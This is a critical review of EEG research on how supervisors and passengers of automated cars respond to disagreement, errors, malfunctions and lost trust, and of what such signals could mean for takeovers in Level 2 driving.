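Bertheau and Herrmann tested 33 licensed drivers with an average age of 24. Participants sat in a shielded room and watched a simulated self-driving car approach a junction on a screen, seen from the driver's position. The video paused when the car stopped at the line, and participants pressed a key to show whether they would turn left through the next gap in the oncoming traffic or wait. The car then either turned or waited, and participants rated its behaviour from 1 (completely unacceptable) to 7 (completely acceptable).

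Each person judged 200 turns over two sessions. The researchers told participants that the car made elaborate decisions based on data, but a random number generator determined its behaviour, so it went against their choice in half of the trials. The researchers timed the brain response from the first video frame in which the car moved off or stayed where it was.

The N2, between 251 and 431 ms, was larger when the car went against the participant's choice (partial eta squared of .32). The P3, between 439 and 689 ms, did not differ significantly (p = .39).

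People whose N2 increased more also rated the two kinds of behaviour further apart. The correlation was .47 at the front of the head (p = .006), .25 at the centre and close to zero at the back. The analysis was exploratory, and with 33 people the true frontal correlation could plausibly be from about .15 to .70. Because the analysis compares people with one another, it does not show that one person's N2 is larger for an outrageous manoeuvre than for a slightly annoying one, as a warning system would require.

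The car went against participants' choices as often as it followed them, so rarity cannot explain the larger N2. But participants may still have expected the car to agree with them more often than it did. In the practice trials, the car always followed their choice, and participants who believed the car was competent had reason to think it would judge a gap as they did. If this expectation caused the effect, the N2 difference should shrink over the 200 trials as participants learn that the car follows their choice only half the time. Comparing early and late trials would test this.

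There is also a visual difference between the conditions. Participants chose to turn in 70% of the trials, while the car turned in only half of them. As a result, about 70% of the trials in which it followed their choice showed it turning, and about 70% of those in which it went against their choice showed it waiting. Suppose that the sight of the car turning evokes a voltage T and the sight of it waiting evokes W, whatever the person had chosen:

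- choice followed: 0.7T + 0.3W
- choice contradicted: 0.3T + 0.7W
- difference: 0.4 × (W − T)

So 40% of any purely visual difference between turns and waits would appear as an effect of disagreement. Bertheau and Herrmann find the N2 increase especially noteworthy because it mostly occurred when the car did nothing and the view stayed the same. A visual cause is still possible, since movement in the comparison trials could have evoked a positive response that made the N2 in those trials look smaller. Comparing turns only with turns, and waits only with waits, would remove this visual difference.

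A real difference in the N1, an early visual response, would strengthen the visual explanation, because the N1 responds strongly to the physical properties of an image. However, the published N1 results are inconsistent. The abstract and results report no difference, but the conclusion reports one. The printed F value for the comparison is 9.90 with a p value of .27, although an F that large would give a p of about .004.

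Participants also had to commit to an answer just before the car moved, which supervisors of real cars rarely do. They could have taken the car's action as feedback on that answer, especially if they believed the cover story. The correlation with the ratings is some evidence against this, because people who thought they had misjudged the gap should have found the car's behaviour acceptable, yet those with the largest N2 increase disapproved of it most.

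In most of the disagreements, the car was more cautious than the participant. Each person saw about 69 trials in which it waited when they wanted to go, but only about 30 in which it turned through a gap they had rejected. The car never crashed, even on the riskier turns. Over time participants accepted more of the small gaps, which Bertheau and Herrmann interpret as growing trust. Subject to the visual problem, the experiment is good evidence that the brain responds to an unwanted decision, but it provides little evidence about how the brain responds to a dangerous one.

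### Why the moral dilemmas gave a different result

*Event-related potentials reveal incongruent behavior of autonomous vehicles in the moral machine dilemma* (Bertheau, Boetzel and Herrmann, 2025) reports a second experiment with the same volunteers, run during the same two sessions. Thirty-four of them saw pictures from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about unavoidable crashes. In each picture, a self-driving car had to kill one of two groups, for example three pedestrians or five passengers. Participants chose whom to spare and then saw an artificial intelligence's supposed decision, with skulls above the victims. Each of the 100 dilemmas appeared twice, once with a decision that matched the participant's choice and once with the opposite decision.

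Here disagreement enlarged the P3 between 322 and 422 ms (partial eta squared of .23). It had a stronger effect on the late positive potential, which it enlarged between 500 and 900 ms (.43). This sustained wave grows when people see something emotional or personally significant. The P3 difference appeared over the front and centre of the head but not over the parietal region, so Bertheau and colleagues interpret it as a P3a, a sign that the decision surprised people.

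| | Left turns | Moral dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| What participants saw | A video of a car turning or waiting | A still picture with the victims marked |
| Consequence of disagreement | A delay, or a turn that succeeded | The deaths of people or pets whom the participant had chosen to spare |
| Share of disagreements | 50% | 50% |
| Components tested | N1, P2, N2, P3 | P3, late positive potential |
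| Larger with disagreement | N2 | P3, late positive potential |

Part of the contrast arises because the researchers did not analyse N2 in the dilemmas or the late positive potential in the left turns. However, the P3 window for the dilemmas lies entirely within the N2 window for the left turns. During that tenth of a second, disagreement seems to have made the voltage more negative in one experiment and more positive in the other, so the different labels cannot explain the whole contrast.

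The most obvious explanation is the difference in stakes. A decision to kill the wrong people should produce a stronger emotional response than a decision to wait for another gap. The ratings fit this explanation, since they differed more between acceptable and unacceptable decisions for the dilemmas (d = 3.28) than for the turns (d = 2.09). If N2 and P3 overlap in time, a large positive response to the deaths could also hide a negative response to the disagreement.

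But the pictures also differed in content. Participants strongly preferred to spare the larger group, so a contrary decision usually killed more characters and put more skulls on the screen. The late positive potential could reflect the number of deaths or the changed image, and might have been just as large if participants had viewed the pictures without choosing. Matching the two groups for size would help separate the effect of disagreement from the effect of more deaths.

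The moment of recognition was also much clearer in the dilemmas, where the decision appeared all at once and was final. In the junction videos, a car that began to turn might still have caused a collision, and participants had to watch to find out. Another explanation for the missing P3 effect, offered by Bertheau and Herrmann, is that a car turning through traffic attracts attention whether or not the person agrees with the turn. If the P3 is already large in both conditions, disagreement has less room to increase it.

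Neither component is therefore a general marker of an unacceptable decision. A detector trained on the moral dilemmas might rely on a late positive wave and miss the same person's disagreement at the junction.

### When driver assistance contradicts the driver

Disagreement with the car is easier to define when a person is driving, because they have an intention of their own. *Decoding neural correlates of cognitive states to enhance driving experience*, by Chavarriaga, Ušćumlić and colleagues, reviews experiments in which a car displayed its prediction of where the driver would turn next. Twenty-three people steered and controlled the pedals themselves in a simulator, and eight did so in a real car on a closed road without other traffic.

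Road signs showed the drivers which way to go at each junction. As they approached, the car displayed grey arrows for all possible directions, and a second later one arrow turned green to show the car's guess. The guess was wrong 30% of the time, or about 45 times in the roughly 150 guesses each driver saw.

The brain responses to the grey arrows were the same before correct and wrong guesses, as expected, because these arrows did not yet reveal anything. Between about 200 and 600 ms after the green arrow, the responses differed over the front and centre of the head. As a control, the grey arrows show that this difference depended on the guess and was not there beforehand.

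Chavarriaga and colleagues then tried to identify wrong guesses from single responses. They used linear discriminant analysis, which finds the weighted sum of EEG measurements that best separates two groups. The measurements came from selected electrodes and moments between 200 and 700 ms after the green arrow. On trials left out of training, the classifier's average accuracy was about 68% in both the simulator and the real car.

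The review does not specify how the 68% accuracy was calculated. If it is the share of all guesses that were classified correctly, it is slightly worse than the 70% a program would get by calling every guess correct, without reading any EEG. If it gives equal weight to correct and wrong guesses, chance is 50%, and 68% shows a real but modest ability to tell them apart.

Even on the favourable reading, most alarms would be false. If the classifier recognises 68% of both wrong and correct guesses, then in 100 guesses with 30 errors it would flag about 20 of the errors and 22 of the correct guesses. If only one guess in 100 were wrong, it would still flag about 32 correct ones. Chavarriaga and colleagues regard the result as a proof of concept, and suggest that a car could learn from even unreliable signals.

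Encouragingly, accuracy was similar in the simulator and the real car, so movement and electrical noise did not erase the signal. But the real-car test had few drivers, and a wrong arrow did not affect where the car went. The researchers cleaned the recordings only with simple threshold methods, so the responses could also have included eye movements, such as a glance back at the road sign after an unexpected arrow. Wrong guesses were also less than half as common as correct ones, so the experiment does not separate disagreement from surprise.

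### Steering failures and running off the road

In *Investigating multilevel cognitive processing within error-free and error-prone feedback conditions*, Pulferer, Guan and Müller-Putz (2024) studied responses to a car leaving the road, which almost anyone would consider an error and which develops gradually. The 26 participants worked in pairs. One person in each pair steered a simple yellow car, seen from above, while the other watched the same picture on a separate screen. They later swapped roles, so each person's responses to steering and watching could be compared directly.

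In one condition, the car followed a winding road by itself and the driver only pretended to steer. In another, the driver had full control on a straight road. In the two error conditions, the computer disabled the steering whenever the car came within a fifth of the screen's width of the centre line. The car then slid across the road and out the other side before the driver regained control. The road was narrow with clear edges in one error condition, and wide and blurred in the other.

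When the car steered itself perfectly, brain responses did not differ significantly between the two roles. When the steering failed, observers showed weaker responses over the front and centre of the head than those who were steering. The researchers traced the stronger activity to the caudal anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in monitoring performance, though EEG gives only an approximate location.

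Arm movements probably do not explain the whole difference, because people also turned the wheel when pretending to steer. But only people in the error conditions were trying to correct the car, so the difference could reflect responsibility for the outcome, planning a correction, or frustration with a wheel that kept failing. A Level 2 supervisor's role falls somewhere between pretending to steer and trying to correct the car.

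Pulferer and colleagues expected the blurred road to make errors feel less urgent and produce a weaker brain response, but they found no difference between the two error conditions. Participants may have cared little about the road's edges because nothing could happen to them, so this result is weak evidence about responses to real danger.

The team also tried to reconstruct the car's sideways position from the EEG with a neural network, a program that learns patterns from examples. They then calculated the correlations between the reconstructed and actual positions.

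| Condition | Person steering | Observer |
|---|---|---|
| Car follows the winding road by itself | .82 | .66 |
| Full steering control | .17 | .14 |
| Steering failures, clear road | .35 | .24 |
| Steering failures, blurred road | .38 | .23 |

The car made no errors in the condition shown in the first row, so the high values there do not show that the network detected errors. The car swung from side to side in a perfectly regular rhythm, which is easy to learn. During steering failures, the correlation of .24 means that the observer's EEG accounted for about 6% of the variation in the car's position. That figure is probably too high, because Pulferer and colleagues report the highest test correlation reached during 100 rounds of training, whereas an independent test would fix the number of rounds in advance.

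Unlike the wrong arrows, these errors unfolded continuously and violated a goal that both people understood. They were also frequent enough that participants must have come to expect them. The experiment therefore comes closer to isolating the response to perceived error than the response to surprise. But the errors occurred because a person was driving with a broken steering wheel, so the experiment doesn't show how an observer responds when an automated car chooses the wrong path.

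### Obstacles in front of a moving car

Palatinus, Lukovics and colleagues (2025), in *Passenger physiology in self-driving vehicles during unexpected events*, took 41 people around a Hungarian test track twice, once with a professional driver and once in self-driving mode. Participants sat in the front passenger seat, and each ride took about three minutes. The car travelled at up to 60 km/h and swerved around a dummy deer and a dummy child.

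Among the 32 people with usable EEG, the passengers showed no significant change in brain activity when the dummies appeared (p = .60 for one measure and .24 for the other). But they blinked less, and their head movements changed. Their eye movements changed clearly for the deer dummy but not for the child dummy. Palatinus and colleagues interpret these changes as a sign of a greater need for visual information, though the swerve must also have moved people's heads.

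The brain may have responded even though the study found no EEG effect. The researchers removed frequencies below 7 Hz, which excludes most of the theta band and most of the slow activity that makes up N2 and P3. They also averaged the signal from five seconds before each dummy to a tenth of the ride's length after it. In a three-minute ride this is about 23 seconds, so a response lasting one second would have had little influence on the average. Their two measures could detect a lasting change in mood or arousal but were unlikely to detect an error-related potential.

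The events were also not very unexpected by the second ride, because the dummies stood in the same places. Even on the first ride, the child dummy was visible from some distance. The car never erred, since it avoided both dummies. Its path differed very little between the two modes because the self-driving system replayed a human driver's recorded movements.

One EEG measure, frontal alpha asymmetry, differed between the modes. It compares alpha power on the two sides of the forehead, and it was lower in self-driving mode (p = .022), with or without dummies. Some researchers treat a lower value as a sign of wanting to withdraw from a situation. Because the two rides felt so similar, the difference may reflect what passengers thought about the driver more than anything the car did. The effect is small, however, and the interpretation depends on reverse inference.

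### Which experiment isolates which

| Study | Main event | Closest to isolating | What else could explain the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bertheau and Herrmann | Car turns or waits against the person's choice | Disagreement | Seeing movement, or feedback on the person's own choice |
| Bertheau and colleagues | A decision kills the group the person would have spared | Disagreement with moral stakes | More deaths on the screen |
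| Chavarriaga and colleagues | Arrow points the wrong way | A contradicted intention | Surprise, since only 30% were wrong |
| Somon and colleagues | Aircraft chooses a path into obstacles | Perceived error | Slight rarity, and the difficulty of judging |
| Pulferer and colleagues | Car slides off the road | Perceived error | Loss of control and frustration |
| Palatinus and colleagues | Car swerves around a dummy | None: surprise and mild danger occur together | The swerve itself |

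The best way to isolate surprise is to change how often an event happens while keeping its meaning the same, for example by comparing responses to one machine when it errs 30% of the time and when it errs 70% of the time. No experiment in the table does this. Pezzetta and colleagues used frequent errors to show that theta does not depend on rarity alone, but their participants watched an avatar, not a car.

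Danger is the least studied of the four. Researchers could vary it while keeping it low by having a car make the same small steering error beside an empty verge and beside a row of soft barriers. If the barriers changed the later positive response but not the N2, this would support the idea that the later response reflects the stakes and the N2 reflects the mismatch.

The errors that Level 2 drivers must catch are also far rarer than any in these experiments. It takes about eight errors to get a stable average of people's brain responses to their own mistakes, and probably at least as many for a supervisor's responses to the car's errors. If the car made one error in 100 manoeuvres, eight errors would take 800 manoeuvres. Bertheau and Herrmann needed about 80 minutes for 100 left turns, so at their pace the recording would last almost 11 hours, and by then sleepiness would be affecting the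 responses.

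## Trust in the automated car and its traces in EEG

A supervisor who has seen the car make a mistake may trust it less and watch it more closely. Several teams have looked for this loss of trust in the EEG. They have found signals that change when a machine becomes unreliable or drives badly, but in every case something other than trust could have caused the change.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

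Researchers who study automation often use Lee and See's definition of trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of "uncertainty and vulnerability". *An EEG-network-metric based approach to real-time trust inference in human-autonomy teaming* (Bales, Hayman and colleagues, 2025) quotes this definition. It implies that people don't need to trust a machine if they can predict its behaviour perfectly or if its mistakes don't affect them.

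Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the automation on or not stepping in, and complacency is reliance with too little checking. People usually rely more on what they trust, but not always. A tired driver may leave the car in control despite distrusting it, while a driver who trusts it completely may still watch the road because the rules require it. In *Neural Correlates of Trust in Automation*, a review of 11 brain imaging studies, Hopko and Mehta (2021) note that misplaced trust does not always affect what people do.

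Trust calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's reliability. Suppose two drivers each believe their car handles 99.9% of manoeuvres correctly, and each looks away during 10% of manoeuvres, chosen at random. One car actually handles 99% correctly and the other 99.99%.

| Per 10,000 manoeuvres | 99% reliable car | 99.99% reliable car |
|---|---|---|
| Errors the driver expects | 10 | 10 |
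| Errors the car makes | 100 | 1 |
| Errors while the driver looks away | 10 | 0.1 |
| Calibration | Too much trust | Too little trust |
| Likely mistake | Missing the car's errors | Overriding correct manoeuvres or switching the system off |

At Level 2 both drivers should watch constantly, so the second driver's mistake is interfering with a car that was driving well, not watching too much.

Experience corrects such beliefs slowly. In the worse car, the chance of 100 manoeuvres in a row without an error is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, so more than a third of people who try it would see nothing wrong in their first 100 manoeuvres. In the better car, the chance is 99%. Even a brain measure that read trust perfectly would give the same result for these two drivers. Telling which of them was in danger would require the cars' true error rates.

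### How a trust study works

Researchers try to raise or lower people's trust in a machine, usually by changing how often it errs or how it drives. They collect trust ratings, record whether people intervene, and look for EEG activity that changes with these measures.

Researchers can collect trust ratings during a drive. In the simulator experiment behind *TRUCE-AV* (2025), participants rated their trust from 1 to 10 through a pop-up on a console while the car kept driving, ten times in the first drive and seven in the second. *A Hybrid Dynamic Model for Predicting Human Cognition and Reliance* (2025), a simulator study of 16 people, also asked participants about their current trust and gave them an incentive to take crashes seriously. Such an incentive is one way to create some of the vulnerability that trust requires.

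Trust ratings can track how trust changes during a drive. Kraus (2019) reports in *The more you know* that trust fell after takeovers and malfunctions, then recovered as the car drove without errors. A malfunction did not cause this temporary fall in people who had received clear information about the system beforehand.

Trust is harder to connect to the EEG. A machine that starts to fail becomes less trustworthy, but it also surprises people, makes them work harder and may frighten them, and each of these affects the EEG. A signal specific to trust should change with trust ratings even when the machine's behaviour stays the same, and should not change when only the behaviour does.

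### An early trust classifier

In *A Classification Model for Sensing Human Trust in Machines*, Akash, Hu and colleagues (2018) tried to classify trust from EEG and galvanic skin response, which measures how well the skin conducts electricity and rises with arousal. They tested 48 people and analysed data from 45.

Participants sat at a computer and only imagined driving a car with an obstacle sensor. In each trial the sensor reported either an obstacle or a clear road, participants chose to trust or distrust the report, and the screen showed whether they had chosen correctly. The sensor was always right in one block of trials and right half the time in another.

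The researchers cut the time between each report and the participant's choice into one-second segments, about 129 per person. They computed 149 measurements from each segment and used an algorithm to select the most useful ones. A classifier that used the same 12 measurements for everyone was right 71% of the time on average, with individual results ranging from 55% to almost 100%. When they selected measurements separately for each person, average accuracy rose to 79%.

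The 12 common measurements worked about as well in 12 people whose data had not been used to select them (73%). But the researchers still trained a separate classifier on each person's recordings, so even this "general" version would need examples of each new driver trusting and distrusting the machine. *Monitoring Trust in Human-Machine Interactions for Public Sector Applications* (2020) notes of an earlier version of the work that the EEG measurements that matter vary substantially between people.

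The 71% accuracy is also less impressive than it looks. The published figures imply that about 56% of the segments came from the unreliable block, so a program that always answered "distrust" would have been right that often. Akash and colleagues also split the segments at random into training and test sets, although each segment overlapped its neighbour by half, so most test segments shared data with a training segment.

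The two blocks also took place at different times. EEG and skin conductance drift as people settle down, tire or sweat, and a classifier can use this drift to tell an earlier block from a later one. Each classifier was trained on data from one person, who completed the blocks in only one order, so having half the participants start with the unreliable sensor does not remove the problem.

Finally, the labels came from the sensor's reliability, so someone who kept choosing "trust" in the unreliable block still counted as distrusting it. Akash and colleagues justify this with an online experiment in which 581 people, on average, trusted the reliable sensor and distrusted the faulty one. That supports the labels for the group but not for every person at every moment. The classifier may have detected how hard it was to decide what to do with a useless report. Akash and colleagues themselves cite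 research that links the same brain regions to problem complexity, anxiety and mental workload when they justify their choice of measurements.

### Disagreement with an AI classifier

Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025) collected ratings throughout the experiment they report in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, although the task was unrelated to driving. The journal eLife published the paper as a reviewed preprint, with the referees' criticisms and before any revision.

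Thirty-four people judged 560 pictures of faces as real or AI-generated. After each choice, a robot icon showed what they believed was an AI's independent verdict. In fact, a program made the "AI" disagree with them in a random 25% of trials. After every 28 faces, participants rated the AI's reliability from 0 to 100%, and the researchers used these ratings as a proxy for trust.

Disagreement made the N2 about 1.3 µV more negative, the P3a about 1.8 µV more positive, and the P3b about 3.1 µV more positive. The size of the P3a effect is uncertain (95% interval −0.15 to 4.19 µV). Disagreement mainly enlarged the N2 when participants had called the face fake, and the later positive response when they had called it real.

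These responses show that people noticed the disagreement, but not that they trusted the AI less. Agreements were also three times as common as disagreements, so surprise could explain much of the effect. In Bertheau and Herrmann's junction experiment, where the car contradicted people half the time, disagreement affected the N2 but not the P3.

EEG activity also varied with changes in a participant's reliability rating from one block to the next, a result more relevant to trust. This activity occurred about 380 to 50 ms before participants pressed the key, while they were still looking at the face and did not yet know the AI's verdict. Roeder and colleagues had tentatively expected the ratings to relate instead to the P3 after the verdict.

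This result comes closer than most to showing a signal that follows trust while the machine's behaviour stays the same, because the AI agreed in 75% of trials in every block. But something other than the AI's behaviour must then have changed participants' ratings. Roeder and colleagues suggest that people drew on confidence in their own judgements. They did not ask participants how confident they were, so the experiment cannot separate confidence from trust. Tiredness or boredom over a long session could also have affected both the EEG and the ratings.

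The relationship also varied between people. At one electrode, in the trials where the effect was strongest, it was positive in 25 participants and negative in nine. A monitor that assumed a positive relationship in everyone would give wrong readings for those nine.

The eLife referees doubted that the task measured trust. Participants classified the faces correctly about half the time, no better than guessing, and they could not tell from the AI's disagreements whether they were right. The study did not compare the AI's feedback with feedback from a person or a simple computer program, so the responses may not be specific to AI. Participants also had nothing to lose if the AI was wrong, unlike people in a car that might crash.

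### Responses to unreliable machines

In their review, Hopko and Mehta found that EEG studies that varied a machine's reliability repeatedly showed higher activity over the front and centre of the head when trust was lower. The locations were less consistent in studies that varied something else, such as an agent's strategy in a game. Hopko and Mehta therefore warn that the signal may reflect only the effect of reliability on trust. Most of the studies they reviewed were small or exploratory.

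Responses to errors are largest over the same part of the head. *Learning From the Slips of Others* compared algorithms that were right 90% or 60% of the time, and presented them as experts or novices. Reliability affected the size of the brain's response to errors, but the expert or novice label did not. If the label changed how much people trusted the algorithm, this is evidence that the response depends more on experience with errors than on trust. But the label may not have convinced anyone.

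Errors by the more reliable algorithm evoked the stronger response, consistent with the prediction-error account. But the same study linked stronger responses to lower trust. A large response could therefore come from someone who trusted the machine until it erred, or from someone who had already stopped trusting it. Any system that used this response would have to distinguish between these cases.

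### Driving styles and malfunctions

Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physiological Assessment of Driver Trust in Automated Vehicles Under Distinct Driving Styles*, tested whether different kinds of bad driving reduce trust in different ways. Thirteen people supervised a simulated car that drove the same route in three styles. The baseline car drove smoothly. The aggressive car accelerated hard, took corners too fast and hit the kerb, and the hesitant car braked too early, crept forward and stopped for long periods. Participants filled in a trust questionnaire after each drive and could press a "distrust" button at any time. Li and colleagues describe the findings as preliminary and the method as a foundation for larger studies, so the study is effectively a pilot.

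People trusted the car less after the aggressive drive than after the baseline (p < .01), but their trust was not significantly lower after the hesitant drive (p = .77). They also found the aggressive car less competent and felt more uncomfortable with it. However, EEG power over the front of the head fell in the hesitant drive as well as the aggressive one, in all four frequency bands tested, from delta to beta.

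The study cannot establish what caused that change. The abstract describes the order of the drives as counterbalanced, but according to the methods section, everyone experienced the baseline drive first. Growing familiarity or tiredness could therefore have lowered EEG power in both later drives. The researchers analysed the four seconds before each notable event, but the baseline drive had no such events, and they do not explain which parts of it they used for comparison. They also tested many combinations of band, brain region and driving style without reporting a correction for multiple tests.

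Seet, Harvy and colleagues (2022) exposed drivers to malfunctions in a simulated car at two levels of automation. Drivers could take over to avoid danger at Level 3, but had no way to intervene at Level 5, where the car was fully automated. Only at Level 5 did trust fall and EEG activity change after malfunctions. Seet and colleagues interpret some of the EEG changes as a sign of a stronger desire to regain control, and propose frontal alpha as a neural correlate of trust.

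*An EEG study of human trust in autonomous vehicles* (Xu, Dragomir and colleagues, 2022) used a similar design with 50 people. It shares two authors with Seet and colleagues' paper, so the two may not be independent. Xu and colleagues treated the electrodes as a network, linking those whose rhythms kept steady timing with one another. Malfunctions did not lower trust when drivers could take over (p = .82), as in Seet and colleagues' experiment, but the network measures still changed in that condition.

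| Study and condition | Trust ratings | EEG |
|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, aggressive driving | Fell | Frontal power fell |
| Li and colleagues, hesitant driving | No significant change | Frontal power fell |
| Seet and colleagues, malfunction with takeover possible | Did not fall | No disruption found |
| Seet and colleagues, malfunction without takeover | Fell | Frontal alpha and connectivity changed |
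| Xu and colleagues, malfunction with takeover possible | No significant change | Network measures changed |
| Xu and colleagues, malfunction without takeover | Fell | Network measures changed |

If the EEG specifically reflected trust, it would change only in the rows where the ratings fell. Seet and colleagues' results fit this pattern, but the other two studies' results do not.

Neither exception is strong. With 13 people, Li and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate fall in trust during the hesitant drive. The differences Xu and colleagues found were tiny, such as 0.192 against 0.189 on one measure, and they tested several measures. Their degrees of freedom also suggest that they compared 38 recordings with 38 others as if these came from different people.

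Even Seet and colleagues' result has another possible explanation. Their drivers lost trust in the condition where they could only watch as the car headed for a crash. Fear or frustration could have changed the EEG independently of the loss of trust. The condition with takeovers is a poor control for this, because its drivers had something to do during the malfunction. Still, the finding is relevant to Level 2, where drivers can always intervene. They may lose little trust in the car after an error they catch themselves, even if the error shows that the car needs closer supervision.

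### Passengers at an airfield

In *Physiological measurements in social acceptance of self driving technologies* (Palatinus, Volosin and colleagues, 2022), 38 volunteers rode along an airport runway in a Tesla. A professional driver drove first, and then the car drove itself. Each ride lasted two to three minutes. The volunteers sat in the front passenger seat and were not responsible for the car.

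In the 31 people with usable EEG, frontal alpha asymmetry was lower when the car drove itself (p = .004), which the team interpreted as less positive feeling and perhaps lower trust. Arousal, measured as the strength of fast rhythms relative to alpha, did not differ significantly (p = .08). This is some evidence that the lower asymmetry did not simply reflect excitement, although the study may have missed a small difference in arousal.

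But the main analysis compares the two rides and does not relate the asymmetry to ratings of trust in the car. The self-driving ride always came second, so the initial excitement may have worn off by then. Participants also found it less smooth than the ride with the human driver, and a person can dislike a jerky ride without doubting that it is safe. The group's 2025 experiment, in which the car replayed a human driver's movements, also found a lower asymmetry in self-driving mode. This makes smoothness a less likely cause, but mood and novelty could still explain the difference.

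Researchers do not always interpret a lower asymmetry as a sign of withdrawal. According to Palatinus and colleagues, Seet and colleagues found that alpha fell on the right but not on the left during malfunctions. This also lowers the asymmetry (right alpha minus left alpha), but Seet and colleagues interpreted it as a sign of approach, because drivers wanted to take control. Both interpretations can fit low trust, since a distrustful person might want either to get away from the car or to take over from it. This makes it hard for any result to count against the idea that the asymmetry reflects trust.

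### How to separate trust from what comes with it

None of these results isolates trust. Arousal could explain the effects of aggressive driving and of malfunctions that people could not correct. Workload could explain Akash and colleagues' result, and Hopko and Mehta caution that trust tends to fall as workload rises. In the face task, confidence could explain the link between EEG and ratings, and disagreement and surprise could explain the N2 and P3. *An EEG-based non-linear state-space model for trust inference* reports that earlier studies linked trust to activity spread over many frequencies and brain regions. One would expect this if those studies had measured several different mental states.

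A better experiment would vary trust while keeping the car's behaviour the same. Researchers could show everyone the same automated drive but tell some people that the car had an excellent safety record and others that it had a poor one. Kraus's findings suggest that information given in advance can affect trust. The drive would include long uneventful stretches and a few small errors, and participants would rate their trust, effort and confidence in their own ability to intervene. Skin conductance would help track arousal. If trust has its own EEG signature, that signature should differ between the groups during the uneventful stretches, even among people with similar effort and arousal.

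Comparing people who make the same effort could also remove a real effect of distrust. Distrust may affect brain activity mainly by making people watch harder. If so, people who make the same effort would have similar EEG whatever they think of the car, and there would be no separate signature of trust to find. This would hardly matter for safety, because a monitoring system could measure how closely the supervisor is watching without estimating their trust in the car.

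### What EEG could add to ratings and gaze

The best argument for a neural measure of trust is that asking people about trust changes the situation. Hopko and Mehta point out that a survey interrupts the task, may draw attention to trust, and encourages people to give the answer that an employer or society expects. A driver may also become complacent without noticing it, so a rating would stay the same while the risk grew. EEG records continuously, requires no answer, and might reveal a change before the driver's behaviour does.

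Bales and colleagues provide some of the most direct evidence that trust could be estimated from EEG. Ten people supervised a simulated robot arm placing equipment on the International Space Station. The arm's accuracy switched between 90% and 30%, and participants moved a slider whenever their trust changed. The researchers built a separate model for each person to predict the slider's position from EEG. Models that used the synchrony between electrodes generally predicted it better than models that used power, with improvements ranging from a few per cent to more than half.

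These models were far too flexible for the available data. Each used 30 predictors chosen from 170, and one participant had moved the slider only 66 times. The models were also least accurate for people who reported large and frequent changes in trust, for whom a continuous measure would be most useful. Because of blinks, the team excluded all frequencies below 9.5 Hz, so they could not confirm the frontal theta activity that other researchers associate with errors.

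The experiment also weakens the case against ratings. Participants reported their trust between 66 and 281 times during the task, which lasted about an hour. If trust changes over minutes, as Bales and colleagues assume, a rating every minute or so captures most of the change, and EEG's millisecond timing adds little. The models were also trained to predict these ratings, so they inherit any bias in them and cannot show that EEG measures trust more accurately than people report it.

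Gaze is easier to record in a car than EEG, and in Palatinus and colleagues' study it differed much more between the two rides. A measure of how varied the eye movements were had an effect size of 0.205, compared with 0.019 for alpha asymmetry. But Palatinus and colleagues could not tell whether the difference in gaze came from greater alertness or from the car's motion affecting the eyes directly.

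Li and colleagues' gaze results are ambiguous too. The number of fixations longer than 400 ms rose from about 115 in the baseline drive to 201 in the hesitant drive. They suggest this may reflect reduced trust, but a car that creeps and stops presumably takes longer to cover the same route, which would by itself raise the count. The average fixation became shorter.

Gaze does not isolate trust any better than EEG does, and some drivers crash with their eyes on the road. Its advantage is that it records part of what supervisors do, including whether they look at the road at all. For research on trust, frequent ratings are currently the better measure. EEG would add most when ratings and gaze both look normal but the driver has stopped processing what the car is doing. To detect this, researchers need a measure of attention more than a measure of trust.

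## From brain state to taking back control

A supervisor's attention matters most in the few seconds when the car can no longer cope and a human has to steer or brake. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) define takeover time as the time drivers need to regain control of the vehicle, which they note varies widely. If EEG explained some of this variation, a car might be able to identify in advance which drivers need more time. The two studies that tested this most directly had conflicting results. One predicted the quality of takeovers from earlier EEG with 84% accuracy, and the other found no relationship between EEG and the time drivers took to brake. In both, the car alerted the driver when to take over, so neither covers the failures that a Level 2 supervisor has to notice without an alert.

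### The steps of a takeover

Suppose a Level 2 car is approaching a broken-down van that its sensors have missed. The driver has to notice the van, understand that the car will not avoid it, decide whether to brake or steer, move their hands and feet, and then keep the car stable.

| Step | EEG measures that bear on it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | N1 and P3 to the hazard or alert; alpha power beforehand | A response does not show what the driver made of the event |
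| Understand | N2, error-related potential, frontal theta | Surprise can evoke them without any error |
| Decide | P3b, frontal theta | Both also vary with effort and distraction |
| Move | A slow negative wave and weaker beta over the brain's movement areas | They often come only just before the movement itself |
| Stabilise | Frontal theta during steering | Movement contaminates the recording |

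In her doctoral thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving*, Pipkorn (2022) observed that drivers taking back control differed in the order in which they looked at the instruments, put their hands on the wheel, switched off the automation and moved their feet to the pedals.

In a requested takeover, the car's alert greatly reduces what the driver has to notice and understand unaided. The smaller P3 to sounds that some teams found during automated driving would matter here if it meant that drivers sometimes failed to register the alert. In a silent failure there is no alert. *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021) uses that term only for malfunctions and treats limitations described in the car's manual, such as an inability to detect some objects, separately, although the driver gets no warning of those either.

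Stabilising the car can take longer than all the earlier steps of a takeover. *Automation Aftereffects*, by Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, describes simulator studies in which people drove worse, reacted later and swerved harder after a period of automation. In her thesis, Pipkorn reports that drivers looked at the road less than manual drivers did for up to 15 seconds after a request to take over, during which a car at 120 km/h travels 500 metres.

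A short takeover time does not always mean that the driver took over well. *It's about time! Earlier take-over requests in automated driving enable safer responses* (Pipkorn, Tivesten and Dozza, 2022) cites a review estimating that each extra second of warning lengthens the takeover by about 0.27 seconds, presumably because drivers use the time they have. The paper also cites evidence that a driver who switches off the automation quickly may still react slowly to the hazard. An EEG measure could therefore predict takeover time but be of little use for predicting safety.

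### Distances at 120 km/h

At 120 km/h a car travels 33.3 metres every second. If a hazard appears and the driver's brain responds after 350 ms, but the driver acts only after 2 seconds, the distances are:

- brain response: 0.35 × 33.3 ≈ 12 m
- action: 2 × 33.3 ≈ 67 m

The 55 metres between them are almost the distance a car needs to stop from this speed. Under hard braking at 9 m/s², that distance is 33.3² ÷ (2 × 9) ≈ 62 metres, so a driver who brakes after 2 seconds stops about 128 metres beyond where the car was when the hazard first appeared.

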